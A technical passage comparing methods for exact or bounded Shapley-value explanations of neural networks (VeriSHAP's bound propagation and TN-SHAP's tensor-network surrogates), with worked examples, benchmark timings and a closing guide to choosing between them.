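For inputs of 0 and 1, this network of *rectified linear units*, which replace negative numbers by zero, computes the running example:

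$$f = \max\bigl(0,\;x_1-\max(0,\,1-x_2-x_3)\bigr).$$

This example uses the baseline value function at $(1,1,1)$ with reference $(0,0,0)$, so the mask is the network's input. When features 2 and 3 range from 0 to 1, the inner unit also lies between 0 and 1. The output is then between 0 and 1 if $x_1 = 1$, and exactly 0 if $x_1 = 0$. The first bounds on $\phi_1$ are therefore 0 and 1. The table shows what happens when the algorithm splits on feature 2 and then splits the branch without feature 2 on feature 3.

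| Branch | Weight | Change when feature 1 joins |
|---|---|---|
| with 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| without 2 | 1/2 | between 0 and 1 |
| without 2, with 3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| without 2, without 3 | 1/3 | 0 |

After the first split, $\phi_1$ lies between 1/2 and 1. After the second, both bounds equal $1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3$, the exact value. The algorithm does not need to separate {2} from {2,3} because the change is the same for both.

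In the worst case, the algorithm splits until every branch contains a single coalition, which takes exponential time. An analyst can stop it early and still have valid bounds. A strict guarantee requires rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, since ordinary floating-point arithmetic can push a bound slightly past the true value.

VeriSHAP uses *linear bound propagation*, which is tighter than plain intervals. It describes the lower and upper limits as linear functions of the mask and converts them to numbers at the end. For a linear model, the change when $i$ joins a coalition is always the same, so the bounds on it are exact without any splitting.

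For the algorithm to stop early, the change must be constant in the mask within each branch. Boetius and colleagues write that linearity is enough, but in the branch without feature 2, the change equals the mask entry of feature 3, which is linear and still has bounds of 0 and 1, so the algorithm splits again. A program could avoid this second split by averaging the linear functions instead of taking their extremes. Masks that include a given undecided feature carry a share $(r+1)/(s+2)$ of the branch's weight, here 1/3, so the branch contributes $1/2\times1/3 = 1/6$. Averaging gives valid bounds that are at least as tight as those from the extremes.

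### One set of branches for all features

To avoid repeating work for each feature, the implemented version uses the same branches for all features and bounds the values $v(S)$ instead of the changes. The drawback is that it no longer gives exact results for linear models without splitting. For $2x_1+x_2+x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with reference $(0,0,0)$, the values range from 0 to 4. Without further splits, the shared version gives only the bounds $-4$ and 4 for $\phi_1$, whereas bounding the change gives exactly 2. The shared bounds meet only once $v$ is constant in every branch, which for a linear model requires splitting on every feature that affects the prediction.

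Boetius and colleagues trained a network on each of several public data sets and explained ten test inputs per network, using 100 background rows for the interventional value function. The networks had one to three hidden layers of 8 to 64 neurons. The table gives median times in seconds on a GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. "Within 10%" means each Shapley value can be at most 10% of the network's output away from the middle of its interval. A dash means the method ran out of memory or reached the 600-second limit.

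| Data set | Features | Enumeration | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German credit | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Credit default | 23 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Automobile | 25 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel plates | 27 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 | – | – |
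| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 | – | – |

The enumeration column refers to the exact method in the shap package, which ran out of memory above 20 features. Enumeration itself can handle more features than that. With 25 features and 100 background rows, it requires evaluating about 3.4 billion inputs. If every feature is a single input, the automobile network has about 1,900 weights, so the total is about $6\times10^{12}$ multiplications. A GPU that sustains ten trillion multiplications a second would finish them in less than a second. Moving data would add time, but a program that enumerated coalitions in batches might well finish in under 316 seconds.

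Other tests suggest that the exact results involved splitting most of the coalitions. In a comparison on single inputs, plain intervals reached exact values faster than linear bounds on every data set where either finished, for example in 257 seconds instead of 315 for the automobile data. Linear bounds are tighter, so they should have been faster if they had avoided many splits. For steel plates and sonar, no method reached exact values. Linear bounds got within 10% in 86 and 13 seconds respectively, while plain intervals did not get that close.

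The better evidence for VeriSHAP is therefore its bounds on the larger data sets, since nobody can enumerate $2^{60}$ coalitions. Their usefulness depends on the number of features. If 60 Shapley values add up to roughly the network's output, their average is 1.7% of it, and an interval that extends 10% to each side usually won't show whether a value is positive. After 400 seconds on one sonar input, the intervals extended 1.13% to each side, which is enough to identify the largest values but not to rank all 60.

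### Images, network size and failures

Boetius and colleagues also explained a convolutional network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits. They grouped the pixels of an image of a 2 into 64 squares and bounded each square's contribution to the score for a 4, using an all-zero image as the reference. The bounds showed a recognisable pattern after 25 seconds and became exact after 34 seconds, although 64 squares form $2^{64}$ coalitions.

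The choice of reference probably explains much of this success. MNIST images have a background of zeros, so replacing a square without ink by the zero reference changes nothing, and the square needs no split. The run took 512 rounds with up to 4,096 splits each, or at most $2^{21}$ (about 2.1 million) splits, which equals the number of coalitions of 21 squares. If the reference differed from the image in every square, no squares could be skipped in this way.

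The running time depends less on the size of the network than on the shape of the function it computes. On the mushroom data, it grew only in proportion to the number of weights, for networks with up to 32,768 hidden neurons. Smooth activation functions took longer. Replacing the rectified linear units with tanh raised the time for exact values from 25 to 670 seconds, though the bounds were within 1% after 37 seconds.

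VeriSHAP did not reach tight bounds on three data sets with 28, 56 and 58 features. The network for the 56-feature data set, which concerns lung cancer, has only two hidden layers of four neurons each. The width of the first bounds correlated strongly with the number of branches the algorithm needed (0.956 on logarithmic scales), so an analyst can often recognise such cases early.

Exact values can also be used to test sampling methods on real networks. KernelSHAP, run with as many samples as fit into memory, did not match VeriSHAP's accuracy on the three data sets tested. A hundred such runs on the mushroom data took 346 seconds, or about 3.5 seconds each, while computing the exact values took 25 seconds. Boetius and colleagues repeated the runs because a single run gives no estimate of its error. A newer estimator, LeverageSHAP, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. Another, TreeMSR, did well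 on some networks and badly on others, which earlier tests on tree models had not shown.

### Exact values of a fitted tensor network

TN-SHAP, the method of Heidari and colleagues, replaces the neural network with a surrogate, a tensor network fitted to approximate it. The surrogate can cover the whole input space or only the neighbourhood of an input. The method first turns each feature into a short list of numbers. The last number is always 1, and the others are functions of the feature, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$, or the outputs of a small neural network. The surrogate is linear in each list but can be highly nonlinear in the original features.

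TN-SHAP removes a feature by setting every number in its list to zero except the final 1. It then computes the Shapley values by interpolation. Suppose each feature has the list $(x_j, 1)$. A present feature contributes $z(x_j, 1)$ and an absent one contributes $(0, 1)$, so the two sum to $(zx_j,\,1+z)$. Evaluating the surrogate on these summed lists gives a polynomial in $z$, in which the coefficient of $z^k$ is the sum of the surrogate's values over all coalitions of size $k$.

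For 0/1 inputs, the running example equals $x_1x_2+x_1x_3-x_1x_2x_3$. At $(1,1,1)$, the difference between including and removing feature 1 is

$$2z(1+z)-z^2 = 2z+z^2.$$

With the weights 1/6 and 1/3 for coalitions of one and two features, this gives $\phi_1 = 2/3$, the baseline value.

The equations of Heidari and colleagues include the factor $1+z$, but the printed algorithm omits it and uses $(zx_j, 1)$. In the example, this changes the polynomial to $2z-z^2$ and the result to 0. Anyone who implements the method should follow the equations. Integrating $2z-z^2$ from 0 to 1, the integral method from the earlier section, would also give 2/3. Heidari and colleagues keep the interpolation and reduce its instability by choosing better points and a more careful solver.

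Each Shapley value takes $2n$ evaluations of the surrogate, so computing the values for all 60 features of an input takes 7,200. The interaction of a pair takes $4(n-1)$ evaluations, or 236 for 60 features. On data sets from the UCI repository, Heidari and colleagues report that their method is 25 to 1,000 times as fast as KernelSHAP-IQ, a sampling method for interactions, at comparable accuracy. Fitting the surrogate also takes time, but less per prediction when an analyst uses one surrogate for many nearby inputs.

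### Exact for the surrogate, approximate for the network

TN-SHAP's results matched full enumeration on the surrogate. This confirms that the algorithm computes the surrogate's Shapley values correctly, but not that they are close to the original network's. Heidari and colleagues prove that if the values of the surrogate and the network differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every coalition, their Shapley values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. This is because a Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two coalition values, and each difference changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. For interactions of $k$ features, the bound is $2^k\varepsilon$.

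The condition must hold for all $2^n$ coalitions, and a good fit on real data does not guarantee this. In the first section's example, where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, the surrogate $g = x_1$ fits the data perfectly, but its interventional Shapley values are 1/2, 0 and 0, while those of $f$ are 5/12, 1/24 and 1/24. The coalition {1} has value 1 for $g$ but 3/4 for $f$, because the interventional value function combines $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 0$. Since $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the error bound is 1/2, and the largest actual error is 1/12.

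Removing a feature raises a similar problem. If a list contains a cosine and the matching sine, setting both to zero corresponds to no value of the feature, since they are never zero at once. The training data then contain no direct information about how the surrogate should behave when that feature is absent. Fitting the surrogate to coalition values, computed by running the original network on mixed inputs, would address both problems, but only for the sampled coalitions.

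### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what an analyst can claim about the original network.

| Method | Guarantee for the network | Largest reported inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor train of a binarized network | exact value | no timings |
| VeriSHAP | interval that contains the value | exact for 25 features or 64 image squares; within 10% for 60 features |
| TN-SHAP | error of at most $2\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ usually unknown | UCI data sets |

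VeriSHAP or plain enumeration in batches can compute exact values for an existing network with at most about 25 features. A binarized first layer with a few neurons and low thresholds would allow exact values for far more features, but the designer has to choose it before training, and it may reduce accuracy. If speed matters most, a surrogate can be enough, provided the analyst tests it on coalitions as well as on data.

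A verifier could also certify a surrogate by bounding its difference from the network over all masks. This would give a proven $\varepsilon$ and therefore a guaranteed error bound for every Shapley value. However, the surrogate multiplies many features together, and interval bounds on long products tend to be loose, so the proven $\varepsilon$ could be much larger than the true one.
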